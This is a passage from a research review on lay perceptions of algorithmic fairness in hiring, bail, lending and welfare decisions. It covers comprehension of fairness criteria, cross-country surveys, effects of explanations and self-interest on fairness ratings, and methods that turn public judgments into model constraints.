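Their test also worked less well the second time. People who got one question right were often no more likely to get the others right, so the researchers dropped the worst questions separately for each rule. That left four questions for the hardest rule and seven or eight for the others, so the comparison between rules is less reliable. The average score on the remaining questions was 53 per cent. Guessing would have given 38 to 50 per cent, depending on which questions remained, so the typical participant understood little.

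People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school. In the second survey, people who felt sure they could apply the rule did no better than people who were not sure.

More recent work on a purpose-built tool had similar results. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard used four measures, including demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, to show how an algorithm that suggests vacancies treated different groups. The median score on a test of understanding was 39.6 per cent after a tutorial and 43.2 per cent after about 17 minutes with the dashboard. Most of the marks depended on understanding an overall score that combined the four measures, so a low mark did not necessarily mean that someone had misunderstood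 demographic parity. As in the second survey by Saha and colleagues, how well people thought they understood did not match how well they scored.

Most participants could still identify the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. They could do this by comparing the scores the dashboard calculated for each group. People may therefore be able to recognise a disparity without understanding the measure behind it. This favours asking the public to judge outputs rather than choose a formula.

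Professionals who get a long explanation may understand the criteria better. In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) held interviews averaging 75 minutes with 17 people who worked on hiring or diversity in the Netherlands, and explained five criteria one at a time, with pictures. Participants reported understanding many of the criteria well, but did not necessarily find them fair or practical. Because participants rated their own understanding, the study cannot show how much they understood.

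### Why better understanding may reduce approval

In the first survey by Saha and colleagues, people who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, compared with 5.5 for people who agreed with it. The same tendency appeared in the second survey across all four rules, but it was much weaker. The correlation between understanding a rule and disliking it was 0.11, so understanding accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in liking.

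Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule may also see its drawbacks. For example, they may dislike demographic parity because they realise it can require a manager to pass over a better applicant. Saha and colleagues also offer a more worrying interpretation, that the people who least understand a biased system are the least likely to protest against it.

In the second survey, half of the participants said they had answered the comprehension questions at least partly from their own ideas of fairness, although the instructions told them to use only the rule. These participants were worse at explaining the rule and disliked it less, so Saha and colleagues think they had failed to understand it rather than objecting to it.

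If the link between understanding a criterion and disliking it is causal, an evaluator could reduce support for the criterion by explaining it better. If a survey reports 70 per cent support for demographic parity but doesn't test whether respondents understood it, those respondents may be supporting several different rules.

### Four countries and a comprehension test

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey of this kind. A marketing company recruited 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. Participants read about four criteria: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and a simpler criterion, equal numbers. If 200 men and 50 women apply for 20 jobs, equal numbers requires hiring 10 men and 10 women, while demographic parity requires hiring 16 men and 4 women.

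Participants then chose the best criterion for each of three decisions: a company hiring sales staff, a teacher giving art prizes to children who might have had help from artist parents, and a manager giving awards to employees. The analysis included only people who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly.

| | China | France | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
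| Passed the comprehension test, out of 1,000 | 512 | 241 | 496 | 284 |
| Most popular criterion | Equalised odds, though it varied by scenario | Equal numbers | Equal opportunity | Equal opportunity |
| Chose the same criterion in all three scenarios | 37% | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Chose a different criterion each time | 14% | 15% | 15% | 19% |

People's choices varied more by country than by sex or religion. Men chose demographic parity slightly more often than women did, and equalised odds slightly less often. In Japan, many people rejected all four criteria for the art prize, saying that the prize should not depend on a child's parents.

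### What the exclusions do to the result

The test excluded 2,467 of the 4,000 participants. Those who remained no longer represented their countries, even by age and sex, and were probably better educated than those who failed. But education cannot explain why pass rates differed so much between countries. About 69 per cent of the Chinese participants and 27 per cent of the Japanese participants had a degree, yet almost equal numbers passed. Differences in translation, or in how carefully people read, might matter more.

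Passing did not require much understanding either. Each criterion had two questions, so a participant could pass by correctly answering the four on equal numbers and demographic parity, even with every answer about equal opportunity and equalised odds wrong. In the published English questionnaire, the definition of demographic parity mistakenly repeats the definition of equal numbers, although the worked example beside it is correct, and qualified and unqualified people are mixed up in one question about equalised odds. If the American participants saw this version, some may have failed because of these mistakes.

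Some participants would also have passed by guessing. Every question had four options, so a guesser would pass about 11 per cent of the time. If all 759 French participants who failed were guessing, there would have been about 857 guessers in total, of whom 98 passed. Guessers would then make up about 40 per cent of the French sample, compared with 32 per cent in the United States and 12 or 13 per cent in China and Japan. These figures are rough, because some people who failed surely understood a little, but they suggest that the French and American results are the least reliable.

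This makes the French preference for equal numbers hard to interpret. Sasaki and colleagues think it may reflect a French practice of seeking balanced representation in employment. They also acknowledge that equal numbers is the easiest criterion to understand, and that careless respondents may have picked it because it was listed first. When French participants rated their agreement with each criterion separately, the four ratings hardly differed, although a strong national belief in equal numbers should have made that criterion's rating clearly higher.

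Including everyone would have diluted the informed answers with guesses. But excluding people who fail a comprehension test leaves out the views of those with the least education, whom Saha and colleagues expect biased systems to harm most. A survey could include them by showing the decisions each criterion would produce and asking which set is fairest.

### Whether changing one's answer is noise

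Between 30 and 40 per cent of participants chose the same criterion in all three scenarios, and most of the others chose one criterion twice. If people had picked at random from the five options, which included "a different rule", only 4 per cent would have given the same answer every time. So most choices were probably not random, although someone who always clicked on the first option would also look consistent.

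It can be reasonable to use different criteria in different scenarios. Deutsch thought that people apply different principles to different kinds of decisions, and some participants in smaller studies clearly do. In *I think this is fair*, only six participants used the same criterion, or the same combination of criteria, for every applicant characteristic they considered. AI experts more often apply a single criterion throughout.

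The pattern in the four-country survey is less clear. Sasaki and colleagues expected people to give similar answers about hiring and employee awards, since both compare men and women at work. Yet 44 per cent of Americans chose the same criterion for those two scenarios, and 46 per cent did for hiring and the art prize. In France the figures were 48 and 54 per cent. A difference between the two workplace scenarios may explain some of this apparent noise. Men had higher sales in the hiring scenario and women had higher sales in the awards scenario, so someone who wanted to help whichever sex was behind might have had good reason to change criterion.

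Sasaki and colleagues asked about each scenario only once, so nobody can tell which of the two explanations is closer to the truth. Repeating the hiring question a week later would help. If 90 per cent of Americans gave the same answer both times, the scenario would explain most of the switching, but if only 45 per cent did, it would explain almost none.

Researchers have repeated questions in this way for another moral choice, which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), the same people answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changed. Their answers were unstable enough for the researchers to warn that an AI system trained on a single round might not match people's values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 1,227 people through five sessions and found that answers to some of the repeated choices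 were more stable than others.

People's answers may be even less stable for fairness criteria, since a choice between two patients is easier to understand than a choice between equal opportunity and equalised odds. The kidney studies also suggest that an evaluator could repeat a few questions and give less weight to those that people often answer inconsistently.

### Agreement about equal treatment

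People agree more when they judge a plain description of what an algorithm does. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 Americans in total. The algorithm recommended job applicants for interviews in one experiment and defendants for release on bail in the other.

Participants each read one of four descriptions of an algorithm. In the first, the algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group. In the second, an "affirmative algorithm" favoured groups that had historically suffered discrimination. In the third, the algorithm favoured historically privileged groups. The fourth gave no information about groups. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how much they trusted and supported it.

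The algorithm that treated groups equally got the best ratings in both experiments, and its ratings did not depend on participants' politics, race or sex. Most people disliked the algorithm that favoured privileged groups, though liberals disliked it more. People disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more. In bail, participants who were not white rated it higher than white participants did on all four measures.

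Political views predicted trust in the affirmative hiring algorithm and support for it, but Lima and colleagues do not report a similar trend for ratings of its fairness. Some people may have supported the algorithm for reasons other than fairness, such as wanting a more diverse workforce. An evaluator who asked only about support would have found a clearer political split than one who asked about fairness.

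These political and racial divisions were also small compared with the effect of the type of algorithm described. After allowing for other factors, the type accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings in hiring and 24 per cent in bail. Differences in how political or racial groups responded to each type accounted for about 2 per cent.

The consensus on equal treatment does not settle the conflict between formal criteria. The court that detained everyone above a single risk threshold would count as fair by that standard, even though its false positive rates for the two groups were very different. Lima and colleagues did not tell participants that equal treatment could have such results, and some might have changed their minds had they known.

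### Why people disagree about priority

Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. Their descriptions never named a group, so each participant had to imagine one. When participants were asked afterwards, 82 per cent mentioned racial minorities and 23 per cent mentioned women or, occasionally, men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to mention several kinds of group. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to mention racial minorities.

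On this explanation, people who think a group still suffers discrimination see giving it priority as a correction, while people who disagree see it as further discrimination. Race may have mattered more in the bail experiment because Americans often discuss injustice in criminal courts in terms of race. However, the evidence is indirect. The kinds of people who named more groups also tended to favour affirmative algorithms, but this does not show that their beliefs about marginalisation caused their support.

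The researchers also tried to change people's views. Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that employers or courts had discriminated against certain groups and still did, and then rated how fair hiring or bail decisions were. Others only gave the rating, and the rest did neither. Neither treatment detectably changed how participants judged any of the algorithms.

Evidence might still change minds despite this failure. The paragraphs named no groups, so a participant who doubted that black defendants face discrimination read nothing that addressed the doubt. Lima and colleagues suggest that personal stories might work better than general statements. But for now, an evaluator cannot assume that more background information will lead a divided panel to agree.

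### Which personal traits matter

Politics also predicted people's judgments in a survey about the information a bail algorithm uses. In Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, 329 Americans rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant, including the current charge, past offences, age and race. The average rating was 4.06.

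The average rating rose by about 0.24 points with each step from "very liberal" towards "very conservative", a difference of nearly one point between the extremes. Age, sex, race and education had no clear effect on the overall average. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records lower, by 0.8 points for serious offences and 0.7 for minor ones.

The result for bail hearings needs some caution. Only about 48 participants had attended one, and the researchers tested ten traits against eight facts, so a few of the 80 comparisons would look significant by chance. The two results for juvenile records are stronger than most and are consistent with each other, but a new survey would have to confirm them.

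Liberals and conservatives still ranked the eight facts in almost the same order. Both thought the current charge and past offences were the fairest to use, and both put race and sex near the bottom. A panel with more conservatives might therefore give every system a higher score without changing which one comes first, in which case an evaluator could trust the ranking more than the scores.

Lima and colleagues found that liberals rated the affirmative hiring algorithm, which gives priority to marginalised groups, about as highly as the one that treated groups equally, while conservatives rated it about as poorly as the one that favoured privileged groups. A panel's political make-up could therefore decide whether such a system ranks near the top or bottom.

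### People who depend on the decision

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) compared people who claim welfare benefits with people who do not, in three studies with a total of 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first two studies, participants said whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle a claim, when the program was faster but wrongly rejected more people. None of the studies asked about fairness criteria.

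In the first study, a representative sample of Americans answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. But claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, scoring 5.9 points lower. A British study of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, found a similar gap of 5.7 points.

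Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points. British non-claimants overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits did not predict noticeably better.

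*Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary by the Max Planck Society, describes this as overestimating claimants' trust in AI. It links the findings to Amsterdam's Smart Check, a fraud-detection program the city suspended. It also reports that letting people appeal to a human slightly increased trust, but in the original study this option had no statistically significant effect on their preferences.

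The third study helps explain the gap. When 402 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs from their own point of view, claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants may have assumed that people who urgently need money care most about getting a quick answer.

### What a population average conceals

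Claimants made up about a fifth of the representative American sample. The two groups' averages differed by 5.9 points, which put the overall average 1.2 points below the non-claimants' and 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that set its policy by the overall average would therefore match the preferences of people who will never use the system more closely than those of the people who will.

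The gap between the groups is still small compared with the differences within them. In the British study, when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the standard deviation of people's answers was 28.7 points. Many claimants must have been keener on the AI than many non-claimants, so separate averages for each group would hide most of the disagreement.

Grouping people by their answers can reveal a small group that cares about fairness, which an overall average could almost hide. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 American crowdworkers to choose the better of two job-matching models in each of 20 comparisons. They estimated how much weight each person gave to seven measures, four of performance and three of fairness, then sorted people with similar weights into five groups.

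The groups are only as reliable as the estimated weights, though, and 20 choices are few for estimating seven weights. Participants also judged which model was better, not which was fairer, so someone who chose the more accurate model might still have thought the other was fairer.

Adding more people to a survey makes its average more precise but does not correct the balance between groups. A representative panel of 100 Americans would include about 20 benefit claimants, too few to measure a gap of six points when individual answers vary this much. An agency that wants to know what claimants think has to recruit far more of them than their share of the population would provide, as Dong and colleagues did in their second and third studies.

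## Experiments on what else changes fairness ratings

Some researchers have kept an algorithm's decisions the same and varied the circumstances, such as who benefited, who made the decision or how the organisation explained it. If ratings change in these experiments, a fairness score can rise without any change in who gets the job or the loan.

### Winning and losing

Workplace research had already shown that people tend to approve of procedures that favour them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) compared the size of this effect with the effect of bias against a group. The 579 participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who read about an invented algorithm for awarding the site's Masters qualification. This qualification gives workers access to better-paid tasks, so the participants believed they had something to gain.

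Some participants saw an algorithm with error rates between 6.2 and 6.5 per cent for every sex, age group and race. Others saw one with large gaps, such as 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women. Each participant then submitted a worker ID and learned whether they had passed, which was actually decided at random. Finally, they rated the algorithm's fairness from 1 to 7 on six statements.

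Failing lowered the average rating by 1.03 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), and bias lowered it by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). The statistical model gives these ratings for someone who had expected to pass:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates for all groups | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Unequal error rates | 4.5 | 3.5 |

People who passed therefore gave a biased algorithm higher fairness ratings than people who failed gave an unbiased one. The size of the difference depends on the example, and a larger gap in error rates might have affected the ratings more.

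A worker who knows she is good at her job learns from an unexpected failure that the algorithm makes mistakes, so she has a reason other than self-interest to rate it lower. But this cannot easily explain the answers of the 153 people who expected to fail. Among them, those who passed gave higher ratings than those who failed, although an unexpected pass should also have made them doubt the algorithm. Self-interest is the simpler explanation, though some of these people may have expected a failure they did not deserve.

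The personal result affected fairness ratings least among people with a postgraduate degree, and more among women than men. An evaluator could avoid this influence by asking only people with no stake in the decision, but would then lose the judgments of the people it affects.

### Humans and algorithms

People also judge a decision partly by who made it. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, ran an online experiment that varied whether a manager or an algorithm made each of four managerial decisions. Participants found both equally fair for tasks they thought of as mechanical. For hiring and evaluating work, they found the manager fairer, because they thought algorithms lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgments.

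Even when participants rated a manager and an algorithm as equally fair, they attributed the manager's fairness to the manager's authority and the algorithm's to its efficiency and objectivity. A panel could therefore give both the same score while judging them by different standards.

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found that people considered algorithmic decisions about employees less fair than identical decisions by humans. They attribute this to a belief that algorithms are reductionist, turning a person's qualities into numbers and ignoring the context. For example, an employee whose sales fell because she spent a month training two new colleagues might expect a manager to take this into account and a program to count only the sales figures. Employees also felt less committed to an organisation that evaluated them by algorithm.

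Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency when they combined 67 effects from 21 studies with 7,818 participants in *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. On average, people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and more threatening than human ones, and were less attracted to organisations that used them. The results varied between cultural regions, but not with a sample's average age or share of women.

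Individual studies disagree more than this average suggests. *Perceived algorithmic fairness* (Ochmann, Michels and colleagues, 2024) cites some studies in which people judged algorithms fairer than humans and others that found no difference. Lee's results suggest that the type of task explains part of the disagreement.

Adding a human reviewer may not raise fairness ratings much either. Wang and colleagues told some participants that staff would consider the algorithm's decisions case by case, and others that the algorithm's decisions were final. The two groups' ratings differed by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance.

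The preference for human decisions matters most to an evaluator when an organisation is considering replacing its staff with a model, because a panel might rate the model as less fair even if it would make the same decisions as the staff. If the panel compares two models, the penalty should apply to both and have little effect on their ranking, unless one sounds more mechanical than the other.

### Explanations and presentation

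European law gives people some rights to information about the logic behind important automated decisions. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested four ways for organisations to provide this information. The examples in the table are invented.

| Style of explanation | What the person learns | Example for a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each fact counted for or against them | Your existing debts counted strongly against you |
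| Sensitivity | What would have changed the decision | With £2,000 more income, you would have got the loan |
| Case-based | What happened to a similar person | A past customer with your income and debts did not repay |
| Demographic | How often people like them get each result | 40 per cent of applicants of your age get this loan |

In interviews with 19 people, some participants liked explanations that showed the applicant what to do differently. Others objected to any prediction based on other people. One called it "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another pointed out that an employee might do well after a promotion even if a similar colleague had done badly.

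The researchers then showed 325 online participants 12 decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, all unfavourable to the person concerned. Each participant saw either the same style of explanation throughout or no explanation. The style made little difference to most ratings. In the loan cases, it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in how fair people found the process, a figure calculated here from the published statistics.

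A different design produced larger effects. Another 65 people read about someone turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. Explanation style accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in how fair people found the loan process. Case-based explanations received the lowest ratings, particularly compared with sensitivity explanations. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and concentrate on the cases, while people who see several styles notice the differences between them. Participants also had some reason to think that the four lenders made decisions in different ways, so they may have been rating the procedures as well as the explanations.

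An evaluator who showed each panel member one explanation could therefore conclude that explanations hardly matter, but could conclude the opposite after showing each member all four.

Ochmann and colleagues tested the effect of presentation in a setting closer to a real application. They invited 801 people to apply for well-paid places in a company's future market studies, and divided them into eight groups that differed in how much they learned about the selection algorithm and whether it had human-like features. Both changes mainly affected ratings of interpersonal and informational fairness, which concern respect and explanation. But all four dimensions of organisational justice contributed to how fair people found the algorithm overall. A company might therefore improve its algorithm's overall fairness rating with a friendlier, more informative interface while selecting the same people.

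Information can also raise the fairness rating of a process that most people would probably reject. Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, asked crowdworkers about hiring algorithms. Those who learned about both the outcome and the decision-making process gave higher fairness ratings than those who learned only about the outcome, even when the process used gender as a main feature.

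Other information makes people less satisfied with the same decisions. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which is known as multiplicity. By one estimate, 44 per cent of predictions on the COMPAS data depend on which of several similarly accurate linear models a developer chooses. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked people to rate a model, told them about multiplicity and then asked the same questions again.

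After learning about multiplicity, participants were more inclined to think that the model's outcomes might be unfair, but no more inclined to think it was wrong to use the model. Their overall view of its fairness did not change significantly. Most wanted a human expert to decide the cases on which models disagreed, and they strongly opposed using just one model or choosing at random. Random choice was the least popular option, although some philosophers have recommended it as the fairest.

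### What the questionnaires measure

The rating may mix fairness with other things. Wang and colleagues averaged answers to six statements, including that the process was fair to job-seekers, that it would lead to "great hiring decisions" and that it would make mistakes. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of questions, was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. This suggests that the six statements measure something in common, but that could be general approval of the algorithm. A hiring tool that became more accurate without treating anyone more fairly could get a higher rating.

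Binns and colleagues noticed a similar problem in early testing. People treated questions about justice as another way of asking whether they agreed with the decision. To prevent this, they added a separate question about agreement. They also dropped questions from the organisational justice scales about whether people had been able to express their views, because participants found them hard to interpret for a computer's decision. As a result, the questionnaire did not measure voice, one of the main influences on how people judge procedures at work.

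As in workplace research, answers about different dimensions are correlated even when researchers ask about each one separately. In the study by Binns and colleagues, ratings of whether the process was fair had a correlation of 0.69 with ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome, and 0.40 with ratings of whether people understood the process.

*Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) reports a study of who people think should receive services. Prompting participants to consider fairness made no systematic difference compared with asking who "should" get the service. This is reassuring for comparing surveys with slightly different questions, but it also suggests that an evaluator may learn little from asking about fairness beyond what people would like to happen.

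These differences make the research hard to combine. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations and found that they defined and measured fairness in many different ways. In some computer science studies, for example, "procedural fairness" meant only that a model used acceptable information, while social scientists usually included consistency and the chance to overturn a decision. Eleven studies were about criminal justice and seven about work. At least 23 took place in the United States, and almost all the evidence came from Western democracies.

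*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) presents a bilingual questionnaire for university students in Bangladesh, intended to widen this evidence. The questions cover ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertisements, educational recommendations and AI assistants, as well as different kinds of error and levels of risk. Questions about local services should produce more informed answers than questions about American bail hearings, but students are a narrow sample of the country's population.

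### When ratings ought to change

Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, propose that an explanation should raise fairness ratings of fair systems and lower ratings of unfair ones. They call ratings that change in this way appropriate fairness perceptions. If a lender refuses women because they are women, for example, a good explanation should make people angry. Many studies instead treat a higher rating as a sign that an explanation has worked, which Schoeffer and Kuehl argue makes sense only if the system is fair.

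Some made-up ratings out of 7 show the difference:

| | Fair system | Unfair system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Reassuring explanation | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Revealing explanation | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The reassuring explanation produces the highest average rating but doesn't help people tell the two systems apart. The revealing explanation is much more useful for this, though it lowers the average from 4.5 to about 4.2.

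Schoeffer and Kuehl designed an experiment to test this using 480 records of home-loan applications. One model would approve men and women at the same rate, and the other would decide wholly or mostly by gender. Each participant would see refusals from only one model, either with one of the four explanation styles that Binns and colleagues used or, in the control group, with no explanation. An explanation style would count as having failed if participants who saw it rated the fair model no higher than the unfair one.

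The researchers also check that participants care about the criterion the unfair model violates, because people who see nothing wrong with unequal approval rates have no reason to lower their rating when they discover such a gap. This precaution is sensible, but it means the researchers must decide what counts as fair before they can judge whether a rating is appropriate.

Few people would dispute that deciding loans by gender is unfair, but there is no such agreement when formal criteria conflict. In the earlier example, a researcher who believes in predictive parity would expect appropriate ratings to favour one model for group B, while a researcher who believes in equalised odds would expect them to favour another. The experiment can show whether people notice a violation of an agreed standard, but it cannot settle which standard to use.

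### Whether explanations help people spot unfairness

An earlier experiment came close to the test that Schoeffer and Kuehl proposed. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (*Explaining Models*, 2019) showed more than 160 Mechanical Turk workers different styles of explanation for a model that predicted reoffending, and varied how fair the model was. Some styles were better at exposing problems with the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in a particular case. Participants also considered some styles inherently less fair than others. An organisation that chose only one style could therefore hide a problem that another would reveal, even if every explanation it gave was true.

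The experiment on the Masters qualification is somewhat encouraging. Saying that the organisation published details of its algorithm did not raise fairness ratings in general, but it increased the penalty for bias by 0.49 points. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.93). The effect is also odd, because all participants saw a table of error rates whether or not the organisation claimed to publish anything. They seem to have reacted to the claim of openness rather than to extra evidence of bias.

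Who built the algorithm mattered even more. For algorithms with hand-written rules, no published information and no human review, bias lowered the fairness rating by 1.07 points if an outside company had built them, but by only 0.10 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. This was partly because participants who passed rated the in-house algorithm lower even when it was unbiased. The error rates were the same in both cases, so the size of the drop in rating was not a reliable guide to how biased the algorithm was.

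The hiring study by Juijn and colleagues is the clearest warning. Information about the process raised fairness ratings, even though it revealed that gender was a main feature. If using gender this way is unfair, the ratings should have fallen. Some participants may not have thought it unfair, for instance if they believed it would help women get jobs. Otherwise, they were rewarding the company for being open about an unfair practice.

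Rasel and colleagues describe two other experiments. In one, which simulated shortlisting job candidates, people's fairness ratings rose as the researchers made the algorithm fairer. The other compared five styles of explanation, including one based on audit findings. The explanations improved people's understanding, but fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation.

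A more recent experiment examined people's decisions rather than their ratings of a system. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with recommendations from an AI system, and some with recommendations and a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers used each criminal history for black and white men and women, so differences in the records could not explain differences in parole decisions.

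Participants treated ethnic groups and sexes more equally when they saw the charts than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were themselves balanced, and adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone had. The charts did not cover sex, so their content cannot directly explain why bias between men and women fell. Because the researchers generated the bias figures at random, the experiment shows how people react to a warning but doesn't show whether they can recognise a biased model.

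On balance, people seem to respond more reliably when they can see how a system treats different groups than when they learn how it works. The table of unequal error rates lowered ratings, and the dashboard for job seekers and human-resources staff helped most people find the most disadvantaged group. Descriptions of the process sometimes expose unfairness and sometimes make people more accepting of it. None of these experiments shows that a general explanation will make fairness ratings accurate.

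### Two ways to understand the effects

On a narrow reading, fairness ratings should measure only who gets what, so a rating that changes with the explanation, the decision-maker or the rater's own result contains an error. This reading suits an evaluator choosing between predictive parity and equalised odds, because both criteria concern the distribution of decisions and mistakes.

Read broadly, fairness also includes the procedure and how people are treated. If a bank starts telling refused applicants what to change and they rate it as fairer, they are responding correctly to a real difference. Workplace research supports this reading as a description of what people mean by fairness.

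In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair system must pass a formal check and also seem fair to the people it makes decisions about. They expect people to judge a system by their mental model of it, meaning their idea of what it does and why, which may come from careful thought or superficial cues and may be wrong. Their framework is still at an early theoretical stage, but it suggests that, on the broad reading, a change in the rating is easier to defend if people have learned something true about the procedure than if a friendly interface has reassured them.

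The two readings treat the experimental effects differently:

| What changed the rating | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The rater passed or failed at random | Error | Error |
| A human made an identical decision | Error | Justified if the human really could consider more |
| The person received a true and useful explanation | Error | Justified |
| The interface seemed more human | Error | Justified only if people were actually treated better |
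| The rater saw other explanations for comparison | Error | Mostly error |
| The rater learned that an equally accurate model would decide differently | Relevant to the outcome | Relevant to the outcome and the procedure |

The effect of personal outcomes is the most damaging because it can't be justified under either reading. The preference for human decisions is harder to classify. It reflects a real difference in procedure if a manager would have listened to the employee who spent a month training her colleagues. But if the manager would have looked only at the sales figures, the employee rated the human decision higher because of a false belief about the manager.

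The hiring algorithm that used gender is also a problem for the broad reading. Under that reading, the company can get credit for disclosing the process, but that credit belongs to informational fairness. If disclosure makes people think the process itself is fairer, their judgment of the procedure has become less accurate.

### What developers could do to raise the score

A developer could raise an algorithm's fairness rating by choosing whom to survey. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that, if half the workers who apply for a qualification pass, surveying only those who passed would raise the average rating by about 0.52 points compared with surveying everyone. Removing the algorithm's bias would raise it by 0.40. A biased algorithm could also match the rating of an unbiased one by passing about 38 more workers in every hundred, whether or not they deserved to pass.

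Changing the explanation would also be easy. A lender could try several styles on a test panel and keep the one with the highest rating, without asking whether it helped people notice mistakes. Binns and colleagues worry about explanations that raise perceived justice by exploiting cognitive biases. Repeatedly choosing the highest-rated version would have this effect even if the developer didn't intend to manipulate anyone.

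A lender could raise the score through real improvements, such as correcting more mistakes, giving applicants useful advice or hiring staff who could overturn a refusal. But these cost more than a new interface, and a single fairness score gives the lender no reason to prefer them.

Better survey design would remove some of the easier tricks. Evaluators could include the same ratio of successful to unsuccessful applicants for every system, use a standard explanation, and report each dimension separately. They could also include a model that everyone agrees is unfair, and discount the answers of any panel that fails to rate it lower. The drawback of a standard explanation is that developers would gain nothing by writing a better one.

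Evaluators who accept the broad reading would also need to check the facts behind the ratings. If a lender's score rose after it introduced appeals, they would need to find out whether staff read the appeals and ever changed a decision. The lender's records would be a better source for that than the panel.

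## Projects that built lay judgments into a decision system

In the experiments so far, people rated systems, but nobody rebuilt a system based on their answers. A few projects have tried to go further, some by turning judgments into a number or constraint that a program can use to train or check a model, and others by bringing people together to agree on a criterion or rule. The city of Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about a model for screening welfare applications, and they told the city to stop.

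### Counting who approves of the inputs

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, scored models by the information they use. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether it was fair to use each input, and defined a model's score as

process fairness = people who approve of every input the model uses / all people asked.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues scored a model by the share of people who approve of every input it uses. Suppose 95 of 100 people approve of using a defendant's current charge, and 40 approve of using the criminal records of the defendant's family. A model that uses only the charge scores 95 per cent, while a model that uses both scores at most 40 per cent. Adding an input can lower the score but never raise it, so a builder has to weigh public approval against accuracy. The researchers wrote a fast program to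 find good compromises between the two. On two real datasets, they found that using only widely approved inputs made a model's outcomes little less fair, but always reduced its accuracy.

People can answer the question used in this method without understanding error rates, and the earlier survey on bail suggests that liberals and conservatives would rank the inputs in much the same order. But the method cannot settle a conflict between criteria, because the three versions of the model for group B, which equalised different quantities, could all use the same inputs and would then have the same score. A builder could also raise the score without changing any decisions by replacing an unpopular input with a popular one that carries the same information.

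### Asking which people are alike

Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar any two people are, and few people could write one down. Christopher Jung, Michael Kearns and colleagues found a way to do without it in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. They show people pairs of individuals and ask whether the model should treat the two alike. Each "yes" becomes a constraint on the model,

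|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ γ,

where h(x) is the model's chance of flagging person x and γ is a small tolerance. A program then looks for the most accurate model that respects the constraints. Because some people's judgments may be impossible to satisfy together, or very costly, the program allows a limited total amount of violation.

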